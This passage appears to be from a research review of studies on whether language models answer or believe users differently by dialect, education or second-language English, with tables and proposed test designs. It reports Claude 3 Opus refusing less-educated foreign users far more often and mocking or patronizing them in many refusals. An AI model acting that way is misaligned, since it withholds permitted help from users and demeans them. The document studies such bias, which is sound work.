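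The tone of the message matters too, since rude messages tend to draw rude replies. Harvey and colleagues searched Groenwold's pairs of tweets for common swear words. In over 10 percent of pairs, the AAE tweet had more of them than its SAE translation, although the translators had instructions to leave most swearing unchanged. Anyone using those pairs to study tone would have to remove such cases first.

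A chatbot can condescend to users without disbelieving them. For example, it can explain in baby talk how to get a heater fixed without doubting that the heater is broken. To learn about credence from replies like those in Fleisig's study, raters would have to mark whether each reply questions what the user reported, for example by asking if the heater is really broken. An answer can reveal disbelief only if it depends on something the user has claimed. Many tests of answers use plain questions, such as which gas plants absorb, in which the user claims nothing.

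### Biographies before the question

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 8B. They used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 multiple-choice science exam questions from SciQ. They put a short biography in the user's own voice before each question. One user is Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston. Another is Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'". Alexei, from a Russian village, and Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai, both write in second-language English.

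The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model didn't choose an answer, averaged over both collections and all the biographies of each type.

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
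| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

The only figure that stands out is Claude's refusal rate for less-educated foreign users, which was about three times the rate for users with no biography. Claude refused less-educated Americans slightly less often than users with no biography, even though Jimmy, a less-educated American, writes *ain't* and drops the *g* from nearly every *-ing*. Nonstandard English was evidently not enough to make Claude refuse, which fits Haq and Saldías's finding that a stated identity affected refusals much more than an AAE instruction did.

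Poole-Dayan and colleagues also judged 43.74 percent of Claude's refusals to less-educated users to be condescending, patronizing or mocking, compared with less than 1 percent for highly educated users and for the other two models. Asked about investing, Claude replied in broken English as though it were the villager, explaining that people in "my village" don't worry about such complicated money matters. In another reply, it declined to answer because the question seemed to be outside "your life experiences in your small village".

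In the first of those replies, Claude seems to have treated the biography as a role to play, which is an easy mistake when a life story comes right before an exam question. In the second, it answered according to what it judged suitable for the user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may teach models to withhold an answer from a user they might mislead, even when they can answer correctly and do so for other users. That would mean doubting the user's ability to understand the answer, but not disbelieving the user, who had only asked a question.

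The accuracy results vary more than the refusal results. On TruthfulQA, all three models answered significantly less accurately for less-educated users and second-language writers than with no biography. Another experiment paired biographies with the same hobbies and similar wording, so they differed mainly in education. This table gives the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

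| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's 26-point drop in accuracy for the less-educated Iranian is alarming, though some of it may come from refusals, which count against accuracy here. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed. Llama 3 did nearly as badly for the highly educated American as for the less-educated Iranian, so education and origin can't explain most of its drop. The mere presence of a biography can't explain it either, because Llama 3 scored between 89 and 91 percent with another set of biographies, based on those of real PhD students. Something else in the wording of these four biographies probably lowered its accuracy. Comparing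 each of these users with the no-biography score would make Llama 3 look biased against all of them, so it is fairer to compare the biographies with one another.

Even that comparison can't isolate writing style, because the biographies also state education and origin. Testers would need to try Jimmy's biography in SAE, and his writing style without the biography. To find out whether a model believes him less, they could also have him report a specific observation. Jimmy and Alexei both say they repair old cars, so either could describe an engine that stalls only when cold. If the model disregarded that detail but accepted it from Dr. Williams, it would be doubting a user on the subject he knows best.

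The team presented the paper at a conference in January 2026, according to MIT News' *Study*, so the findings can look newer than they are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all replaced the models tested. Researchers would need to repeat the test to find out whether current models mock less-educated users.

### Thinner answers from newer models

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, ran a related test on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took 60 low-risk health questions, such as who can have the HPV vaccine and how it works. They wrote each one in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial register, and with signs of high or low health literacy. The high-literacy versions use accurate medical terms and a clear structure, while the low-literacy versions use looser, less technical wording. Adding different openings brought the total to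 4,320 prompts for each of five models.

The models left more out of their replies when questions used low-literacy wording. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for missing substance, such as thresholds, timelines, warning signs and next steps, with 5 the worst. Low-literacy wording raised the score by 0.117 on average, with increases in all five models. Colloquial register made no difference (−0.003). The models almost never deflected a question or added excessive disclaimers, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in the 230 replies they checked.

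The result for register is more relevant here because it suggests that casual English alone doesn't lead users to receive less information. The effect of low-literacy wording is real but small. In English, opening with a phrase such as "According to ADA guidelines" raised the score by almost as much (0.116) as low-literacy wording did, even though citing a medical association gives no reason to doubt a user's credibility.

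The low-literacy effect may also be partly reasonable. One original question asks about the "osteoclast activation mechanism" in osteoporosis. Someone who asks in plain words why bones get weak after menopause may not want the same detail. Xu and colleagues penalized only missing content, not simple wording, but a plainer question can be a request for less content. A tester could check this by making every version ask explicitly for the cause, the warning signs and the next step. If the low-literacy replies still left more out, the models would be omitting information that these users had requested. Those answers would be worse, but they wouldn't show that the models gave the users less credence, because the prompts ask for information and make no claims that a model could doubt.

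Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied second-language English. They took requests for writing help that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate each one into English at different levels of skill. Skill ranged from 1 to 4 on separate scales for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). They sent 5,000 of these translations to 34 open-weight models, and another model scored the replies out of 5. They gave it a good translation of each request so that garbled wording wouldn't distort its scores.

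A one-point increase on a scale was associated with replies that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher in quality. Making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points. Moving from the bottom of one scale to the top could therefore matter about half to twice as much as a tenfold increase in model size.

Content and mechanics had the largest effects, but content concerns what a request says more than how it is written. The instructions for the top level called for specific, relevant details, and those for the bottom level called for vague ideas. A vague request for an email will produce a vague email whoever sends it. Grammar is a better test of form, and it had a smaller effect. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar even went with slightly worse replies. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models give worse replies to people because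 their grammar sounds foreign.

The models mostly didn't copy users' spelling and grammar mistakes, but they did match looser organization and plainer vocabulary. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants help writing a formal letter because their own English is weak. The models may have been imitating the user's style. A tester could check this by naming the reader, such as a landlord's lawyer, in every request. If the gap in quality closed, imitation would be the explanation. If it didn't, the tester should check whether the models had understood the weaker requests. People who compared 100 of the translations with the originals rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning, so translation had changed the meaning of some requests as well as their English.

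### A shopping assistant that missed the question

Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, the assistant in Amazon's shopping app, rather than a bare model. Rufus became available to customers across the US in September 2024. The researchers took example questions that Amazon had published, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean, and used Multi-VALUE to convert them into five dialects. They also made copies of each version in lowercase, in lowercase without punctuation, and with typos. They typed the resulting 720 prompts into the app themselves.

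Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than to SAE, and typos generally made its answers worse. A missing *is* caused most of the failures on product questions. When a shopper looking at a jacket asked "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus usually found the answer on the page, but it usually showed other jackets if the question left out *is*. It failed on 25 of 36 questions without *is* (69 percent) and on 6 of 108 with it (6 percent).

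Without the verb, *this jacket machine washable* looks like something a shopper would type into a search box, and Rufus responded with a search. That is misreading, and it would be odd to call it disbelief, because the shopper had made no claim. The comparison also comes close to settling the matter. If Rufus were reacting to AAE speakers, other features of the dialect should have caused trouble even when *is* was present. And the failure wasn't limited to AAE, because Singaporean English leaves out *is* too. (Scores on reasoning tests translated into dialect raise the same question about misreading.)

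The evidence is weaker than the total of 720 prompts might suggest, because the 144 prompts about particular products seem to be only six questions in 24 versions each. Rufus may also have changed since the test. But the failure is easy to understand and check for, and a shopper who encounters it gets no help, regardless of how favorably the system would rate them.

### Factual answers that depend on earlier conversation

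Users also reveal who they are over a whole conversation. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had given their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They placed each conversation before a fixed question, as though the user had gone on to ask it, and recorded the probabilities the model gave *yes* and *no*. For questions about pay, the model named a salary. The answers should not have depended on who was asking. The table shows the main patterns in Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, with white users and men as the reference groups.

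| Subject | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to see a doctor | Both models said yes more often to most non-white users, but less often to users of mixed ethnicity | Qwen said yes less often to non-binary users |
| Legal rights | Qwen gave Black users more favorable answers and users of mixed ethnicity less favorable ones | Llama gave women and non-binary users more favorable answers |
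| Eligibility for benefits | Less consistent than for gender | Both said yes less often to women and non-binary users |
| Politically charged facts | Both gave Hispanic users more liberal answers and Black users more conservative ones | Both gave women and non-binary users more liberal answers |
| Starting salary | Both suggested lower pay for non-white users | Llama suggested higher pay for women, and Qwen for non-binary users |

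In some subjects, the models responded differently to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. But with thousands of conversations per question, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The largest average gap in salary was just over $400. In the other subjects, the average shifts by ethnicity and gender were around 0.1 or less in log-odds, and a shift of 0.1 raises a probability of 50 percent to only 52.5 percent. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues also chose the questions each model was least certain about, where a small influence has the most effect.

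The study's design does not fully support the paper's title, because the conversations differ in topic as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so the results for Black users may reflect where they live or what they discussed. The final question was in the same standard English for everyone. A stronger test would rewrite the user's side of one conversation in another dialect without changing its content.

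The medical result is also evidence against disbelief, because models that doubted non-white users' symptoms should have sent fewer of those users to a doctor. Disbelief is a more plausible explanation for the benefits answers, since the model must rely on facts the user states, such as income. A model that tells an eligible woman she doesn't qualify may have doubted her figures or misapplied the rule. Asking it how likely her stated income was to be correct, before asking about eligibility, would show which.

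### When the patient's report is the evidence

Medical answers are the best place to look for signs that a model gives a user less credence, because a doctor or a chatbot often has little evidence except what the patient says. A model that gave less credence to a patient's account would have less reason to conclude that anything was wrong.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took patients' questions from a Reddit forum and a set of invented cancer cases and rewrote each one in nine ways. Some rewrites changed or removed the patient's gender, and others added hedges, exclamations, typos or extra spaces, or put everything in lowercase. Four models, the largest of them GPT-4, answered the questions. The researchers recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or referral. They also sampled replies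 to the original messages repeatedly and subtracted the changes that occurred without any rewriting.

The table covers advice about managing at home. Each figure is the increase in percentage points over that background rate. The last column counts only cases where clinicians' own answers showed the patient needed more care.

| Rewrite | Advice changed | Newly told to manage at home | Wrongly told to manage at home |
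|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hedged language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (within chance) | 1.8 |

The effect of hedging is poor evidence of unfairness here, as it was in the job interviews, because a patient who hedges is claiming less. Colorful language can also change the message, because a patient who writes *wow* about chest pain may seem less worried. Writing in lowercase doesn't change what the patient reports, so the 5-point increase for lowercase messages is harder to justify.

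But typos had a weaker effect than lowercase. If the models gave less credence to careless writers, typos should have had at least as strong an effect. Gourabathina and colleagues describe the results as general brittleness, and don't claim that any particular change reliably shifts advice in one direction. They also report that overall accuracy didn't change, so the extra mistakes about care must have come with improvements elsewhere. In a separate test of diagnosis, accuracy fell by about 7 points after almost any change, including extra spaces. Clinicians had written those cases, so lower credence in patients' writing can't explain the drop.

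The study's rewrites also represent dialect poorly. Gourabathina and colleagues used typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English, but neither is typical of second-language English.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and models react to style in the same way, using 800 clinical texts, four models and 36 medical students. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The models almost never suggested managing at home, while the students did so far more often. The researchers concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students'.

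Mutual information is a bad measure for that conclusion. It measures how much knowing the answer to the original message reduces uncertainty about the answer to the rewrite. It is low when answers are unstable, but also when nearly all the answers are the same. A model that recommends managing at home in 2 of 100 cases and never changes its answer scores 0.14 bits. A student who recommends it in 50 of 100 cases and changes 20 answers after the rewrite (ten each way) scores 0.28 bits. By this measure, the student looks more stable than the model, even though the model changed no answers. Since the models' rates for managing at home were close to zero and their rates for ordering tests were close to 100 percent, we can learn little about either decision from the comparison.

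### The physician comparison

The benchmark in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) avoids that problem by counting correct decisions. Ten physicians answered the same three questions about care, and the majority view of three physicians on the original message served as the right answer. The rewrites were milder than the earlier ones. The colorful rewrites added a few words such as *really*, and the uncertain ones added a few such as *maybe*.

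A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, so the most useful results come from cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the rewrite. The last column of the table gives the average change for those cases. This average combines changes of tone with changes of gender, so the effect of style alone may be larger or smaller.

| Who decided | Accuracy on original messages (%) | Change after rewriting (points) |
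|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7 | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7 | −3.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.2 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.9 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 78.1 | −14.2 |

The physicians' decisions held steady partly because the researchers kept only cases in which the majority decision hadn't changed. The models' losses are still a fault, because the rewritten messages contained enough for physicians to reach the same decision. The models also differ too much to support any general claim about how "AI" treats an anxious or emphatic patient. Although the benchmark is recent, all five models are well behind the current ones.

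When these models made mistakes, they tended to recommend too much care, and rewriting often increased that tendency. The 2025 study, by contrast, had found increases in advice to stay home. The direction of the advice can't show how much credence the patients received. Extra care could mean that the models believed them, but doubt can lead to more care as well as less. For example, a physician who doubts a patient's account may order a blood test to check it.

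Independent confirmation could help show whether a model doubts patients who write in AAE or misreads them. A tester would write each patient's message in SAE and AAE, then repeat the test with an added line saying that a nurse has examined the patient and confirmed every symptom. The line shouldn't name the symptoms, because that would translate them into SAE for a model that had misread the AAE. The table gives invented percentages of patients whom a model tells to see a doctor.

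| Support for the symptoms | SAE | AAE, if the model doubts the patient | AAE, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's word | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| The patient's word and the nurse's confirmation | 90 | 90 | 80 |

If the gap arose because the model doubted AAE writers, confirming their symptoms would close it. If the gap stayed at 10 points, the model must have misread the symptoms, taken them less seriously or reacted to the wording in some other way. The method also works for a model that orders more medical tests when it doubts a user, because it should stop ordering the extra tests once the symptoms are confirmed.

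## Telling disbelief apart from misunderstanding

A tenant might write, *My heater be cutting off, but it's on right now*. In AAE, this means that the heater regularly cuts off but is working now. A model that mistakes *be* for *is* will read the message as contradictory and may therefore give it less credence. This harms the tenant as much as prejudice would, but the remedy is different. Before testers attribute a gap in credence to disbelief, they need to know how well models understand AAE and whether misreading produced the gap in their own test.

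### Reasoning questions in AAE

Exam questions are a good test of comprehension because the user claims nothing that a model could disbelieve. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 questions on programming, math, logic and planning. The speakers checked that each other's rewrites sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAE checked that the rewrites kept the essential facts. The team named the matched pairs ReDial and tested models on them in late 2024. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, turned ReDial into a multiple-choice test and gave it to newer models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

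| Model | Study | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | Lin and colleagues | 83.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | Lin and colleagues | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering directly | Lin and colleagues | 86.5 | 81.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | Lin and colleagues | 89.2 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, reasoning step by step | Yang | 73.7 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step | Yang | 91.1 | 88.0 |

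When GPT-4o answered directly, it got 141 fewer questions right in AAE, 113 of them planning questions. Reasoning step by step recovered most of them. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.5, which both reasoned before answering, each lost about three points, though the two versions of the test differ too much to show a trend. A three-point loss on hard questions suggests such models would seldom misread a simple complaint. But the credence gap a tester is looking for may be only a few points, so even rare misreadings could account for all of it.

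Some of the errors were plainly misreadings. GPT-4o took *you gon' write a python function, python_function* as a general remark rather than an instruction to give the function that name. Other differences may come from how the SAE questions were rewritten in AAE. For example, an instruction to encode the answer became an instruction to wrap it up, which is vaguer.

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports larger losses in older models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 71.1 percent in the social sciences and from 82.1 to 74.5 percent in science and math. A language model had converted the questions into AAE, and 93.7 percent kept their meaning when converted back. If the faulty conversions were spread evenly across subjects, they could explain less than half of the loss in the social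 sciences.

The models also explained their answers in simpler English when the question was in AAE. On a readability scale where higher scores mean easier reading, GPT-4's explanations scored 48.5 for AAE questions and 40.5 for SAE questions. The models may therefore have been adapting their explanations to users they inferred were less educated, which would be neither misunderstanding nor disbelief.

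Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, looked for the grammar that causes the errors. They used Multi-VALUE to apply one rule at a time to three sets of questions, then tested three small models. They singled out three damaging rules that several dialects share:

- *it* for *there*, as in *it's a leak in the kitchen*
- a missing *is* or *are* before a noun, as in *she a nurse*
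- *y'all* for *you*

Each rule alone, on the questions where it applied, accounted for at least 45 percent of the accuracy lost from applying all of a dialect's rules. Leaving out *the* rarely lowered accuracy. A reader could easily misunderstand *it's a leak* (meaning *there's a leak*), because *it* might refer to something mentioned earlier. Misunderstanding is a less obvious explanation for the effect of *y'all*, which is common in American English, although the rule also inserts it where the writer is addressing one person.

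Pan and colleagues mainly report results for questions that a model had answered correctly in SAE, which exaggerates the drop in accuracy in AAE. Google's Gemma 2B got 34.1 percent of MMLU questions right in SAE and 34.2 percent in AAE, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. But if we count only the questions it got right in SAE, its accuracy falls from 100 percent to 84.4 percent in AAE. A model that guesses a lot will get some questions right by luck and then get some of those wrong on a second attempt, even in SAE. This selection counts those new errors but leaves out the questions that the model got wrong in SAE and right in AAE.

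*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem with one of its measures. Speakers rewrote 400 items in six regional varieties, and ten models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6.5 percent of cases for the central dialects. Reviewers judged that 6.5 percent of all the rewrites had lost the original meaning and another 21.4 percent had kept it only partly, so some of the changed answers may have been correct for the question as rewritten.

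Comprehension also depends on how far a variety is from the standard. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) scored comprehension separately from helpfulness. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B had a comprehension rate of 99 percent in English, 87 percent in Nigerian Pidgin and 8 percent in Yoruba. Comprehension predicted helpfulness strongly in Yoruba (correlation 0.81) but only weakly in Pidgin (0.15). So when a model gives a worse answer in a variety close to English, a tester can't assume that it failed to understand.

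### Tracing the gap through training

Yang mainly wanted to find out where the loss of accuracy in AAE comes from. Yang first checked that a model represented matched texts as similar in meaning, using EmbeddingGemma, a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Similarity was above 0.98 for SAE sentences and their rule-based dialect versions, 0.92 for Groenwold's tweets and their SAE translations, and 0.41 for unrelated texts.

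Yang concludes that models recognize the two versions as equivalent, but the measure depends on wording as well as meaning. Translations of the tweets into French and other languages scored only 0.53 to 0.87, although a good translation keeps the meaning. A high score also can't rule out misunderstanding, since *my heater is cutting off* and *my heater be cutting off* would probably score very high despite meaning different things.

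Yang then compared how models handle the two versions at each stage of processing and training.

The way text is split into tokens at the time of answering is an unlikely cause of the models' errors on dialect text. Groenwold's AAE tweets took about 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE versions. In the rule-based texts, AAE, Appalachian English and Chicano English needed more tokens than SAE, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. If extra tokens caused errors, models should have done well on Singaporean English, but Pan and colleagues found the largest losses for it on two of their three tests. Yang also made nine models read ReDial one character at a time, which removes the difference in how words are split. The gap in accuracy widened in five models and narrowed in four, though the models had learned from text split in the usual way.

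A gradient specifies how training a model to predict a text would adjust the model's internal numbers. Yang calculated gradients for ReDial questions, without training the models, and measured how similar they were. If models learned mainly from meaning, the SAE and AAE versions of a question should produce similar gradients. The average similarity was 0.35 between the two versions of a question and 0.57 between unrelated SAE questions. Deleting 15 percent of the characters in an SAE question had about the same effect (0.36) as converting it to AAE.

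This is less surprising than it sounds, because models learn to predict exact tokens, so two SAE questions on different topics can still produce similar gradients through their shared SAE wording. The models predicted AAE less well, giving tokens in SAE questions about 1.75 times the probability of tokens in AAE questions on average. But the similarity of a pair's gradients was almost unrelated to whether a model answered both versions correctly (a correlation of −0.01 across all the models), so the gradients don't explain the wrong answers.

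**Learning from human preferences.** Yang had ten reward models score the same correct answer to each question, with the question written once in SAE and once in AAE. Eight showed a statistically significant preference for one dialect, which varied by subject. On average, they scored the answer higher after SAE for programming questions and after AAE for logic and planning questions. In another test, the reward models scored single words as answers to a question asking what the greatest thing ever is. Words found only in the AAE texts, such as *wanna*, scored higher than words found only in the SAE texts, such as *regardless*. Neither word is a sensible answer, so this result is weak evidence of how a reward model would treat a real message.

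A simple classifier could tell which dialect a question was in from a model's internal activity at the moment of answering, with at least 99 percent accuracy for all nine models. A model needs this information to treat dialects differently, but having it doesn't prove that the model does so. The clearest finding is that the models' accuracy fell by 3.09 points in AAE, but by only 0.04 to 1.23 points when Yang added random errors to the SAE questions or translated them into other languages.

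Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage of training. The experiments show that models respond to dialect at every stage, but not that each response contributes to the wrong answers. To show that, researchers would have to change one stage at a time and see whether accuracy in AAE improved. Yang does establish that AAE lowers these models' accuracy more than typos do, even on questions where disbelief can't be the reason.

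### Checking for misreading

The most direct check is to ask the model what the message means. Specific questions work better than a request for a summary, because a model can repeat a tenant's words without understanding them. For the complaint above, the tester could ask whether the heater is on now and whether it has cut off before. The tester should ask these questions after the model has stated its credence, or in a separate conversation, because answering them first might make the model read the message more carefully.

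The model should also use the same reasoning setting in both parts of the test. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested how well models could find five features of AAE in excerpts from recorded interviews. With the same instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.84 out of 1 when it reasoned first and 0.62 when it didn't. The lower score was mostly due to the model reporting features that weren't there. If a model reasons about what a complaint means but not about whether to believe it, it might pass the comprehension check and still misread the complaint when judging it.

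Another check is to have the model translate the message into SAE before judging it. Lin and colleagues told models to rephrase each question in standard English and then answer it. This generally improved accuracy for both dialects, but the models still did worse on rephrased AAE questions than on the original SAE questions. Either the translations contained mistakes or the original AAE affected the answers because it was still in the conversation. A tester can find out which by giving only the translation to the model in a new conversation.

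If translation closes a gap in credence, though, the tester still won't know why the gap existed, because translation both prevents misreadings and hides the dialect from a prejudiced model. The tester also needs the answers to the comprehension questions. If a model answered those correctly for the original AAE message but believed the message only after translation, misreading is an unlikely explanation.

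Lin and colleagues also used random typos as a control, adding them to SAE questions until the questions were as hard for a model to predict as the AAE ones. The two larger models they tested did worse on AAE than on SAE with typos, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the drop in performance. But this doesn't rule out misreading, because understanding habitual *be* requires knowing a rule of AAE, while a reader can correct a typo like *brokne* without knowing any AAE.

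A tester can also vary the strength of the evidence in the message. One version of a complaint might say that the bedroom was 48 degrees at three different times last night, and another that it felt a bit cool. A model that understands AAE should respond to that difference as strongly in AAE as in SAE, even if it trusts AAE writers less. The table compares two hypothetical models. One misreads a quarter of AAE complaints, recognizing that they are about heating but not how serious the problem is, and gives those complaints a credence of 0.70. The other understands every complaint but lowers its credence by 0.05 when the complaint is in AAE.

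| Complaint | SAE | AAE, if the model misreads a quarter | AAE, if the model doubts the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Weak evidence | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

When a user gives strong evidence, misunderstanding and disbelief both lower the model's credence, so they look the same. When the evidence is weak, misunderstanding raises credence and disbelief lowers it. This method would fail if the model got nothing from the messages it misunderstood, because its credence might then fall in both cases, but the comprehension questions would easily catch that.

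### Dropping the misread pairs

Once a tester knows which messages the model misread, they can remove them and see whether the gap remains. Suppose the tester sends 500 complaints, each in both dialects. The model accepts only the SAE version of 60 complaints and only the AAE version of 35, and it treats both versions alike in the other 405 pairs.

As with refusals, only the 95 pairs with different outcomes count. McNemar's test, the usual test for such pairs, divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum:

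(60 − 35)² / (60 + 35) = 6.6

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 100 tests (p = 0.01).

The tester then finds that the model misread the AAE version in 40 pairs. The model had accepted only the SAE version in 22 of these and had treated both versions alike in the other 18. The table shows the results after the tester removes all 40 pairs.

| | All 500 pairs | Without the 40 misread pairs |
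|---|---|---|
| Believed only in SAE | 60 | 38 |
| Believed only in AAE | 35 | 35 |
| McNemar statistic | 6.6 | 0.12 |
| p | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Gap (percentage points) | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.2 to 8.8 | −3.0 to 4.3 |

The gap is no longer detectable, which suggests that misreading caused most of it. But the confidence interval still includes a gap of about 4 points, and removing the pairs may have biased the result.

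The tester checked only the AAE messages for misreadings. If the model also misread some SAE messages, it would often have believed only the AAE version of those complaints, which would put those pairs among the 35. If there were eight such pairs, removing them too would leave 38 against 27, a difference of 11 pairs instead of 3.

The model may have both misread some of the 22 complaints and distrusted their writers, so those complaints might have failed even if it had understood them. If this is true of ten of them, disbelief accounts for 48 pairs against 35, and dropping all 22 hides this.

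The misread complaints are probably not typical either. They likely contain more features of AAE, and Hofmann and colleagues found that texts with more of these features set off stronger stereotypes. Removing the misread complaints would leave the mildest AAE, where prejudice would be weakest.

Finally, disbelief can look like misreading. A model that doubts a tenant might restate *I ain't got no heat* as *the tenant may be having heating problems*. A strict grader would mark that as a misreading, and the tester would discard the evidence of disbelief the test was meant to find.

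Survey researchers face a similar problem with people who don't read the questions. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) found in simulations that keeping only respondents who passed three attention checks gave a substantially biased estimate when the checks were imperfect. Those checks came before the experimental treatment. In a dialect test, the comprehension check comes after the dialect has had its effect, so the dialect partly determines which pairs are kept.

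It is better to keep every pair and report both results. The full 500 pairs show how much less often the model believes AAE writers, whatever the reason, which is what matters to tenants. To investigate why, the tester can add the same short SAE statement of the facts to both versions of every complaint and run the test again. If the gap closes, misreading becomes a more likely explanation, though the added SAE also makes the dialect less prominent. In either case, a grader who doesn't know which versions the model believed should check both for misreading.

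### Repeated answers, many traits and sample size

Models' answers are partly random, so a tester should collect several answers to each version of a question. Zhou, Wan and colleagues asked seven models the same 100 questions ten times each and found that every model's answers varied more when the questions were in AAE than in SAE. If a model is usually right in SAE, that extra variation alone will turn some right answers into wrong ones.

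Averaging repeated answers is better than taking the most common one. Suppose a model rates the SAE version of a complaint as credible in nine runs out of ten and the AAE version in six. The most common answer is the same for both versions, which hides a 30-percentage-point difference.

But repetition is no substitute for more complaints. The standard error, which is roughly how far an average is likely to be from the truth, depends on the number of runs and the number of complaints:

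standard error = √[(variance between complaints + variance between runs / number of runs) / number of complaints]

Suppose the true gap varies between complaints with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a single measurement of the gap varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 20 points. Running 100 complaints once each gives a standard error of 2.2 points, and running them ten times each reduces it to 1.2. Running 1,000 different complaints once each takes as many answers as the repeated runs but reduces the standard error to 0.7.

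*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* provides a baseline for how often a model's label changes when the wording changes but the dialect doesn't. The study used a language model to translate 17,479 AAE tweets into SAE and back into AAE, then had six models label each version as positive, negative or neutral. The table shows how often the label changed for four of the models. The last column is an estimate based on the study's other figures.

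| Model | AAE and SAE versions (%) | Two AAE versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 15 | 3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 19 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 47 |

To rule out translation errors, the researchers kept only tweets that had the same label in both AAE versions, and 82 to 95 percent of the disagreement between AAE and SAE remained. But this filter doesn't rule out randomness, because a model that assigned labels at random would keep all of its disagreement. The comparison in the table is more informative. It suggests that dialect explains most of the label changes for Gemma and Phi-4, while DeepSeek and Llama change their labels almost as often when the dialect stays the same.

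Testing many traits at once also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a model has no bias and a tester compares 20 unrelated traits, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction, which De Timmerman and colleagues used, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. By that standard, the p = 0.01 result for the 500 complaints would be significant if belief were the only outcome tested, but not if it were one of ten.

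Both Yang and Lin et al. used the Holm correction, which gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Suppose tests of four outcomes give p-values of 0.004, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.20. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125 for all four, so only the first passes. Under Holm, the second also passes because its threshold is 0.0167, but the third fails because its threshold is 0.025. Testers should choose the main outcome before they see any results, since no correction can account for comparisons they made but didn't report.

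Detecting a small gap between dialects requires many complaints. If the model's verdicts differ in 19 percent of pairs, as in the example, 500 pairs give about a 73 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. An 80 percent chance would take about 590 pairs, or about 3,700 if the true gap were 2 points. If a smaller study finds no gap, the model may still treat the two dialects differently.

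### Models that recognize a test

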